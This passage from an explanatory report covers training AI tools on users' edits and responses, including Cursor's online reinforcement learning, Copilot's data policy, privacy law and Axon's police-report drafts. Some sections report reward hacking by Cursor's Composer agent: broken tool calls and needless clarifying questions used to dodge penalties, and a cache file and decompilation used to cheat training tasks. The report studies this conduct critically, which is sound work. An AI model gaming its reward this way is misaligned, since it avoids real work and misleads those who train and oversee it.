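It is less clear how far the results extend beyond this experiment, which covered only one type of document, from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and tested only supervised fine-tuning on three models that are small by current standards. The filter might also help with preference pairs, which contain the same ungrounded additions, but Jeong and colleagues did not try it. Other researchers with access to MIMIC-III can repeat the experiment, but they can't check the 45% estimate or the real edits behind the categories,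 because Abridge controls that data. Abridge also sells the kind of product under study. This doesn't make the estimate suspect in any particular direction, since a high figure would not help sell the product, but an independent sample from another vendor would be more useful than a larger one from Abridge.

Abridge also uses clinicians' edits to decide which models to release, which avoids some of these problems. According to Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026), the company tests new models for particular specialties on randomly chosen groups of clinicians and tracks star ratings and how much they edit, rewrite or restructure the notes. Ungrounded edits, such as adding the morning's potassium result, should affect the models being compared about equally, because doctors will make them whichever model wrote the draft. But a model that invents a plausible result will seem to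 need less editing whenever the doctor fails to notice. Abridge says it screens new models for invented or misattributed information before releasing them, and the safety of comparing edits depends on how well that screening works.

The edits that the filter removes are still useful because they show what information the model lacks. If hundreds of doctors add a potassium result to their summaries, the developer could connect the drafting system to the laboratory's results. The model could then learn from the same edit to include the result, because the number would be in its input.

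## Cursor's code editor: retraining on users' responses within hours

Abridge uses clinicians' edits to choose between models it has already trained. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, turns users' responses into rewards and has retrained its models on them several times a day. SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build in November. Most of the accounts below predate the sale and use the old name.

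### Choosing when to show a suggestion

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report over 400 million requests a day in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The record of accepted and rejected suggestions is huge, but each entry contains less information than an edit pair, because a rejection alone doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead.

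Bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter for suggestions. In 2022, the filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward:

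- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is 0.15 at a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at a 10% chance, while showing nothing earns 0. The model therefore gets the highest reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. For any other threshold t, a developer can set the rewards for acceptance and rejection to 1 − t and −t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

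Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, show how to derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Every suggestion takes time to check, and an accepted one saves the difference between writing the code and fixing up the suggestion. Ignoring the wait for the model, a suggestion is worth showing when

p > checking time / (writing time − editing time)

If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, writing the code by hand takes 20 and fixing an accepted suggestion takes 8, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. These times vary a lot, so any fixed threshold will be wrong for many suggestions. The variation is also hard to predict: the researchers' best model explained only 13% of it for checking time.

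### Learning from the model's own suggestions

Tab learns through a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing what to do. The update resembles the one for adaptive translation, with the reward R as an extra multiplier:

θ(new) = θ + η × R × ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Here x is the state of the code and y is what the model did. Accepted suggestions have a positive R and rejected ones a negative R, so the update makes suggestions like the accepted ones more likely and suggestions like the rejected ones less likely. Showing nothing has an R of zero and causes no update, but it still becomes more common where suggestions are rejected, because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1.

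Since y is the model's own output rather than a person's correction, the model learns only about outputs it has tried. A single response provides little information, but over many responses the average update points in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

This works only if the data come from the current model. Suppose the old model offered suggestion A nine times in ten and suggestion B once in ten, and an update reversed those proportions. The old log mostly records responses to A, which the new model rarely offers, and contains little about B, which it now usually offers. Training on that log again would keep correcting behavior that the update already changed. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh responses, known as on-policy data. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

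The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement is worthwhile, but it comes mostly from interrupting users less often rather than giving them a larger amount of useful code.

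A higher acceptance rate can also hide a loss. In one simulation, Mozannar and colleagues filtered out 52.9% of Copilot's suggestions, of which users had accepted 8.7%. Out of every 100 suggestions, that removes about 4.6 of the 22.5 that users had accepted. The acceptance rate rises to about 38%, yet programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have used. (The paper gives an even higher rate, 45.6%, but calls it a likely overestimate.)

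### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's agent. Given a request, it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor mainly trains it in simulated coding sessions, but simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an additional loop that uses real people:

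1. The editor records users' responses to the current version, collecting billions of tokens.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the new version is not significantly worse on any of the tests, Cursor releases it to users.

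The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the current model or one very close to it. The responses are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward formula, but it is probably similar to two measures that Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. Cursor uses these measures to test changes to the software around its models. The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to another feature counts as satisfaction, and pasting in an error report counts as dissatisfaction.

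Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are small, though a company that can retrain several times a day could accumulate many of them. They are hard to interpret without the starting rates or margins of error. The training also probably rewarded much the same user responses that the test measured, so the results are better evidence that the loop changes users' responses than that Composer's code became more correct.

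### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer acts through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward.

The policy gradient can teach a model to make broken tool calls without the model planning to. On a hard task, most attempts with valid calls fail, and each failure makes similar attempts less likely. If attempts with broken calls are discarded from training, they aren't penalized, so they make up a growing share of the model's attempts. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

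The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer lost no reward for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Some questions are useful, since requests are often ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many of them worse than editing. Cursor's staff noticed the trend and changed the reward function. Otherwise, Composer's editing rate would have dropped steeply.

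In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab's simplified reward also gives zero for showing no suggestion, which makes sense because the programmer just keeps typing. But someone who gives an agent a task expects it done, so an agent that avoids the task should usually score below zero.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a live loop gives a model more to exploit, including flaws in how the company collects and processes data. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where it simply earns a higher score, because users want their work done and will object. Each attempted hack can therefore alert the company to a flaw in its training system.

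Neither episode supports this very well. Users may have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their annoyance didn't affect the reward. In the second case, users who got an unnecessary question had no bad edit to reject, and staff caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want.

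Training on real use removes some opportunities to cheat. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two such tricks, from training tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the definition of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct code it was supposed to write. A real request for a new feature rarely comes with the answer in a leftover file. But Cursor caught both tricks with automated monitoring, so cheating can be detected in simulated training.

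Users are probably good at catching hacks that waste their time. They are much less likely to catch code that looks right but is wrong. Automation bias, which led physicians to miss errors in AI-drafted messages, could make them miss even more of it. A model that learned to write such code would get good rewards until somebody found the fault.

### Accepted code and correct code

Acceptance is weak evidence of correctness, partly because a programmer can accept a suggestion before running it. Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. The programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted, which may have influenced the labels, but the increase is large.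 A programmer may also reject a suggestion but still use its idea.

Rewarding acceptance can also favour short, incomplete suggestions. The first line of a ten-line suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole, so a model could raise its acceptance rate by offering one line at a time. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues trained a predictor of acceptance on data from 535 Microsoft programmers using Copilot. They then used it to find the cut-off point with the highest predicted acceptance in correct solutions to 164 Python problems. When the context was the problem description and at least one line of the solution, that point fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance was a single token. The predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so this might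 not happen with Tab. Cursor's adjustment for the size of a suggestion could also reduce the problem.

Persistence is a better signal because the user has had time to run the code. But bad code also persists when nobody looks at it, and good code is removed when plans change. Amplifying studied AI agents' pull requests to public projects on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project. In a sample of 230 that became part of larger or company-owned projects in May and June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. Humans reviewed the pull requests from Cursor's agent more often, covering 87.5% of them in such projects and 60% across all projects. These figures show that code often stays in a project without a second person having approved it. They don't measure how much code went unread, because developers may have read it before submitting it.

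Some faults in code take months to matter. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effect on software projects, cites earlier research in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study points out that this acceptance rate doesn't show whether quality declines as such code builds up. Cursor's five-hour training loop is too short to detect such a decline. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which keeps the data on-policy but leaves out any bug that appears the following week. Waiting longer would give a better measure of correctness, but Cursor would have replaced the model many times by then.

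### GitHub's model and its grader

GitHub first used its own pull requests to train the model for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature launched in 2025 that competes with Tab. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the finished code, but not the order of the changes or the attempts the programmer abandoned. They also contain almost no examples of when to leave the code alone.

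GitHub then recorded editing sessions from employee volunteers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. A smaller set of carefully chosen edits worked better than a larger, less selective one. The fine-tuned model outperformed the ordinary models, but it could learn only what good suggestions look like from the recorded edits, not what makes a suggestion bad.

GitHub added reinforcement learning, with a large language model grading each suggestion for correctness and for how easy the change is to read on screen. Developers regularly examine the trained model's output and update the grading criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. This grading doesn't require a record of what a programmer did next, so GitHub can train on much more code than the volunteers produced.

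A grader can penalise a wrong suggestion that a hurried user would accept, and can do so before anyone sees it. But like the general-purpose models that preferred AI imitations to published authors, it can have blind spots, which training could exploit. GitHub uses users' responses to help decide which version of its model to release, but not to train the model directly. It trains dozens of candidates a month and tries the best ones on a small share of real requests. Over one summer it tested nearly thirty, and none was good enough to replace the existing model.

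The table compares each release in 2025 with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming they are relative, to estimate the change in the total number of suggestions users accepted.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Users hiding a suggestion | Total accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
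| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The results of the May release look very much like Cursor's for Tab, though the training was different. In November, the acceptance rate rose by more than a quarter while users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions overall. GitHub says some developers complained of too many suggestions and others wanted more, so no single threshold will please everyone. GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to how each developer responds.

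### Cursor's later models

Cursor's more recent accounts emphasize retraining on live user responses less. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. Staff added some of these rewards after noticing odd habits in the model, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, introduced a way to correct individual mistakes during training. An agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint makes the model more likely to choose a valid tool, and training moves the model towards that choice even without the hint. Like a user's edit, the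 hint identifies the exact place that needed to change, but it comes from Cursor's training system.

In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a larger model built with SpaceX's AI division. The model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor about how developers work with their code and with AI agents. Records of users' work are therefore part of the text the model learns from, as well as a possible source of rewards. Cursor did not say in these announcements whether it still retrains any model on users' responses every few hours.

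## GitHub Copilot and the question of who may train on users' edits

GitHub once recorded editing sessions from employee volunteers to train its suggestion model. Since 24 April 2026, its policy has also allowed it to train on the work of individual GitHub Copilot customers unless they opt out. The data GitHub lists for this use make a detailed and revealing edit log: the outputs a user accepted or modified, the prompts and code sent to the model, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the project's structure, how the user moves through it, and any ratings.

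### What Copilot users agree to

The change covered the individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) but excluded Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and any repository (a project's files and their history) that an enterprise owns. Student and teacher accounts are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026) reports that GitHub explains the difference by saying its contracts with business customers prohibit this use. The protection therefore depends on who signed the contract, regardless of how sensitive the code is.

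GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including its owner Microsoft, and they may use it to develop their own AI. GitHub is not allowed to give the data to outside model companies for their training, although contractors may handle it while helping GitHub train its models.

For private repositories, GitHub promises not to train on content "at rest", meaning files in storage. But when a developer works on a private project with Copilot switched on, the editor sends parts of the project's files to the model, and GitHub may train on what it receives. A file that the developer edits every day could therefore enter the training data piece by piece, though files that Copilot never reads stay out.

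Under GitHub's terms of service, opting out applies only from that day forward. It also doesn't affect a separate licence that lets GitHub train on content in public repositories. GitHub claims no ownership of users' prompts or Copilot's suggestions, but with a licence, it can train on text it doesn't own. The New Stack reports that GitHub may keep the interaction data for up to five years.

GitHub argues that models learn things from real use that they cannot learn from public code. Its evidence is that training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The announcement gives no figures, and acceptance rates can rise simply because a model makes fewer suggestions, as happened with two of GitHub's own releases in 2025. GitHub also says the policy follows industry practice. That claim seems fair, since *How to stop AI companies from training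 on your data* (James, 2026) also gives opt-out instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's AI tools.

Many developers objected to having to opt out instead of being asked to opt in. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* reported 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion thread. Some found the opt-out instructions contradictory, and others disliked that businesses were treated better. One commenter pointed out that code on a personal account might belong to the user's employer. A few credited GitHub for announcing the change with a banner instead of quietly.

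Volunteers may not be typical, so a model trained only on their edits could serve everyone else badly. This is the best argument for opting people in by default. But GitHub had already found that a smaller, carefully chosen set of edits worked better than a larger one. If even one in a hundred of Copilot's more than 26 million users agreed, GitHub would have about 260,000 people to learn from, and it hasn't shown that this would be too few.

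GitHub's earlier position sometimes differed from its later one. An older GitHub page told individual subscribers that it would use their prompts for fine-tuning unless they opted out. By 3 March 2026, according to the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, GitHub's documentation said it did not train on data from any plan.

The policy has widened a little since April. Terms.Law (2026) found in July that it also covered the newer Max plan, and Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* confirmed the same list of plans on 21 October. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would keep Copilot chats on its website for the life of the account instead of 28 days, starting no earlier than 28 September. This leaves more chats to train on later, though keeping a chat isn't the same as training on it. Business administrators can now stop more Copilot tools from reading chosen files, according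 to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). That announcement doesn't extend the control to individual plans, whose data GitHub may train on.

### Several people's interests in one record

An opt-out setting records only the account holder's choice, but a professional's edit often involves other people. A doctor's correction to a note shows the patient's condition as well as the doctor's judgement, and the hospital may have its own claim to the note. A contractor's change to a program may contain code that belongs to a client. GitHub's terms make users responsible for having the right to post material they didn't create, so the contractor is to blame if GitHub receives the client's code because the contractor forgot to opt out.

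Employers have begun to respond. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they first turn training off and get written approval. The rule is sensible, but the university can't easily see the settings on personal accounts.

Edits can also be more sensitive than the documents they come from. A contract may run to 60 pages of standard language, most of which the model could have written. The edit picks out the few words where the professional supplied information the model lacked. Those words make the log valuable for training, and they are often the confidential part of the contract.

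### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, such as the developer who made an edit or a patient named in it, but not a company's trade secrets as such. Article 5 requires a company to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Drafting a letter and training a model are different purposes, so consent to the drafting does not by itself make the training lawful.

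A company training on personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. GitHub relies on "legitimate interests" for users in the European Economic Area and the UK, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. This basis doesn't require consent, but it fails if the person's interests or rights outweigh the company's. Health data needs an additional justification from the list in Article 9, which includes explicit consent but not a company's legitimate interests.

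Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests. They have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. GitHub's opt-out is easier to use because it requires no reason. But a customer whose name appears in a developer's test data has no Copilot setting to change and probably doesn't know the record exists.

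In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these rules to AI in Opinion 28/2024. It set out three steps for relying on legitimate interests:

1. The company identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. It shows that the training is necessary for that interest and that no less intrusive method would do.
3. It weighs the interest against the effect on the people concerned, including whether they could reasonably expect this use.

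The board said that safeguards such as an unconditional opt-out before training and a delay between collecting data and using it can tip the third step in the company's favour. GitHub gave about 30 days' notice and an opt-out, which helps its case. The second step looks harder, because a regulator could ask why data from GitHub's volunteers and Microsoft's employees was not enough.

The board's opinion also holds that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's training data from it, or of getting that data by accident through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the data and, in serious cases, the model. The board left out health data and the question of whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the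 data, both of which matter a great deal for edit logs.

A vendor working for a hospital or law firm is usually a "processor", which may handle personal data only on its customer's instructions. If the vendor decides to train its own product on that data, it counts as a "controller" for that use under Article 28 of the GDPR and needs its own legal basis.

These rules may soon loosen. In October 2026, EU member states approved a change to the GDPR that, according to noyb's *AI* (2026), creates "massive loopholes for AI". Noyb is a privacy group that campaigns against the change, so its description is not neutral. The European Parliament must also agree to any amendment, and the existing rules apply until a final text takes effect.

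### American rules for patients and clients

In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule applies to most hospitals and clinics and to vendors that handle patient information for them. A scribe company is normally a "business associate", which may use patient information only as its contract with the hospital allows or the law requires. The contract may let the vendor use the information for its own "management and administration", but the rule predates language models, and it is unclear whether that phrase covers training a product for other customers. A hospital that cares about this should have the contract state whether such training is allowed.

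Many vendors can avoid the question by first removing patients' identities from the data. HIPAA doesn't restrict properly de-identified data, although the vendor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify it. The rule allows two methods. One requires an expert to determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The other, called safe harbor, requires the vendor to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed addresses. The vendor also must not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone.

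The second method is easier to automate, but it is also more error-prone with free text. Software that searches for names and dates could miss a phrase like "the town's only harbour pilot", which would identify the patient to any neighbour. Neither method requires the patient's agreement.

The default is stricter for lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a "self-learning" AI tool, whose later output may draw on what users typed. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information it would receive and how others might use that information against the client, and can't rely on a general sentence in the engagement letter.

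The opinion applies this even to a tool that only one firm uses, because the model might reveal one client's affairs to a colleague who should not see them. It is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. But under the opinion, a user's account setting cannot replace client consent, and a tool that actually doesn't learn from the firm's data is much easier to adopt.

### Using edits to watch the people who make them

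GitHub's business plans keep Copilot data out of its training, but employers can still get that data. In its privacy statement, GitHub (2026) tells people with work accounts that their employer can obtain their content, their files and details of how they use the service. An edit log is particularly tempting to managers because it appears to measure both effort and skill.

The measurements are easy to misread. In the scribe pilot described earlier, one physician hardly changed the drafts and another rewrote most of the text. A manager could see the first physician as efficient or careless, and the second as thorough or slow to accept new software. Keystroke logs would give the manager even more information.

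A dispute over the tracking of people who produce AI training data for a living shows how detailed such records can get. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, which runs the platform Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow the workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. More than 900,000 freelancers use the platform.

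These are allegations. Scale says it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). European regulators have long doubted this kind of consent, because someone who needs the work can't freely refuse.

Monitoring can also make the log less reliable as training data. If a translation agency penalised heavy editing, for example, its translators would leave more errors in place, and a model trained on their edits would learn to treat those errors as acceptable. A developer that wants edits that reflect people's real judgement has a practical reason to keep figures on individuals away from managers, whatever the law requires.

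### What technical protections leave exposed

Models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, which makes all of these rules harder to follow. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated text from GPT-2 and checked 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised. They found 604 passages that the model had memorised from its training data, some of which included names and phone numbers. Some passages came from only one document, though they were often repeated within it.

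De-identification removes names and other identifiers before training. GitHub says it uses filters for sensitive data and de-identifies or aggregates data when possible. Removing names does not make the remaining facts less confidential, and it protects against a casual reader but not against someone who already knows most of the details. The other side in a negotiation, for example, may recognise a deal from its price and deadline.

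A separate model for each customer keeps one company's edits out of another's drafts. Under business terms published by Microsoft, GitHub keeps a customer's prompts for fine-tuning if the customer has asked for a private model. The vendor still holds the log, and the model can leak information between teams inside the customer's organisation. Small customers may have too few edits to train on.

**Training on the user's device** avoids sending the text to the developer. In federated learning, which Google has used for phone keyboards, each device calculates an update to the model's weights from its own data and sends only that update. The developer then averages the updates from many devices. But Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images and text from such updates. Cryptography can hide each device's update so that the developer sees only the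 total, though the finished model may still have memorised some of the data. Large models are also too demanding to train on most laptops.

**Differential privacy** limits how much the finished model can depend on any one record. Let D be an edit log and D′ the same log without one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

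and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values being stronger, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual method first caps how far each record can move the weights in one update, then adds random noise to the total.

If an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular edit is in the log, and δ is small enough to ignore, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% when ε is 1, which leaves considerable doubt, but 99.97% when ε is 8. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore tells users very little about how well their edits are protected.

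The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a client's secret affects 40 edits and the guarantee covers each edit at ε = 1, the guarantee for all 40 together weakens to ε = 40, which is practically worthless. The vendor can treat everything from one client as a single record, but this requires more noise. Noise obscures rare corrections the most, and these are often the most important for training a professional tool.

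Deleting a record from a stored log is easy, but removing its influence from a trained model's weights is hard. The only certain way is to go back to a model from before the training and train it again without that record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, to reduce the amount of retraining. With 20 equal parts, deleting one record means retraining about a twentieth of the system. Each model sees less data, though, and usually performs somewhat worse. Faster methods adjust the weights directly to suppress a fact, but it is hard to prove that no prompt will bring it back.

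### A law firm's edit, from logging to deletion

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer is selling a subsidiary for $80 million, and its law firm uses an AI service that logs edits. The service drafts a memo about the liability cap, the most the seller would have to repay if its statements about the business proved false. The memo includes the line "The seller should resist any cap above 10% of the price." The client has just told the partner something different by phone, so the partner changes the line to "The seller will accept 15% if the buyer closes by 30 June."

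The two caps differ by $4 million, and anyone who sees the edit pair can learn the client's position from one line. The log also holds the input, which here is the draft sale agreement. If the service records keystrokes, it may also have kept "20% at the very worst", which the partner typed and then deleted.

Before 2 March, the firm should have settled whether it needed the client's informed consent and whether its contract let the vendor train on edits. Opinion 512 calls for that consent if the service learns from what lawyers enter, and a careful client would probably refuse while the deal was open. The contract might have allowed training on edits without anyone noticing.

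The vendor removes the names but leaves in the 15% and the deadline, then fine-tunes its shared model on 1 April. One edit among hundreds of thousands will probably have no visible effect on the model, but the partner made the same change in an email and a set of talking points, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. The filter that Jeong and colleagues designed for clinical notes might have helped by accident. The figure came from a phone call, so the filter should have classed the edit as ungrounded and reversed it.

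The buyer's lawyers are the users most likely to draw the secret out, even without trying. They are working on the same sale agreement, so their prompts resemble the logged input more closely than anyone else's. The risk is much greater if the vendor keeps a shared library of past edits and retrieves the closest matches, because the seller's correction could be the first example the system puts in the buyer's prompt.

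On 10 May, the client learns about the log and asks for deletion. Even in Europe, the GDPR would be little help, because the right to erasure belongs to people and the client is a company. An executive named in the memo could use that right, but only for personal data. The client has to rely on the firm's professional duties and contract with the vendor. If that contract resembles GitHub's terms for individuals, opting out in May would not affect an edit made in March.

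Suppose the vendor agrees to help anyway. It then has to find every copy.

| Where the information is | What deletion involves |
|---|---|
| The firm's own file | The memo usually stays, because the firm needs a record of its advice |
| The vendor's edit log | Deleting the entry, its input and any keystrokes |
| Training files made from the log | Finding the copies, which is difficult if de-identification removed the link to the client |
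| A shared library of examples | Deleting the entry, which works immediately |
| Backups | Waiting for them to expire |
| The model trained on 1 April | Withdrawing it, or retraining without the edits |
| Drafts already sent to other users | Nothing the vendor can do |

The problem in the third row comes from protecting privacy. The more thoroughly the vendor removes identifying details, the harder it is to find one client's edits later. Giving each client a random code and storing the key separately would solve this, but anyone who obtained the key could undo part of the protection.

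The vendor can test the model by giving it the opening of the memo and measuring the probability that the next figure is "15%". If the probability was 0.06 in the March model and is 0.41 in the current one, the current model has almost certainly memorised the figure. If the probability has barely changed, the client can worry less, though a different prompt might still produce the figure.

The quickest remedy is to return to the March model the same day, but every other customer would lose six weeks of improvements. Retraining without the three edits would preserve those improvements, but if it takes until July, the buyer's deadline will have passed. The firm's duty of confidentiality will continue after the sale, so the vendor still has a reason to finish retraining.

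## Axon Draft One: whether drafts of police reports should be kept

The law firm's client wanted the record of an edit deleted. Someone facing criminal charges may want such a record kept, because it could show whether a damaging sentence in a police report came from the officer or from an AI system. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from recordings. Until December 2025, it didn't keep those drafts.

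The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that police reports influence who is charged, and that officers who testify months or years later rely on them to get the details right. Investigators also study them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. The California Public Defenders Association, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), argues that prosecutors usually file charges based on the report, without investigating for themselves.

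### From the recording to the signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the workflow as of May 2026:

1. The officer stops recording, and the software uploads and transcribes the audio. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft.
2. The officer selects the recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. The officer can type or dictate extra details, partly in response to suggestions based on the transcript.
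4. The model writes a draft of roughly 200 to 800 words, which the officer inserts into the report or discards.
5. The officer corrects the draft and fills in placeholders marked "INSERT", which show where the audio lacked necessary information.
6. The officer signs a statement accepting responsibility for the report's accuracy, then submits the report or copies the text into the department's own record system.

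The model uses the audio but not the video. Its input includes no information about a gesture or a smell unless somebody mentions it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. Many of the observations officers add afterwards will therefore be ungrounded edits.

The audio can also cause errors in the draft. In Heber City, Utah, AI report software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Most errors will be harder to spot. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a sergeant there who said the incident was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports".

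Axon says Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report, according to the Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). But the California committee cites a randomised trial that found no measurable difference.

### What the software recorded in July 2025

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police departments' records and Axon's manuals. Draft One's logs showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but they didn't include the draft or the edits. The draft was gone once the officer had copied the text into another system and closed the window. If an officer requested several drafts from the same recording, nobody could later check whether the model had interpreted it differently each time.

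Even finding the reports could be difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the words "Draft One", because it required a disclosure in each report. Axon could produce a list for at least some customers. When a Colorado department was struggling to answer a journalist's request, an Axon employee wrote that the company tracked this internally and exported the data.

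Axon's product manager said the company had chosen not to store drafts because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help it, so every stored draft is another document that someone may have to find, review and hand over. The manager also presented the lack of "extra copies floating around" as an advantage. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

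EFF replied that a word processor records one person's changing thoughts, whereas with Draft One, Axon's system produces a text and the officer changes it. EFF therefore thinks the draft and the edited report should count as two records.

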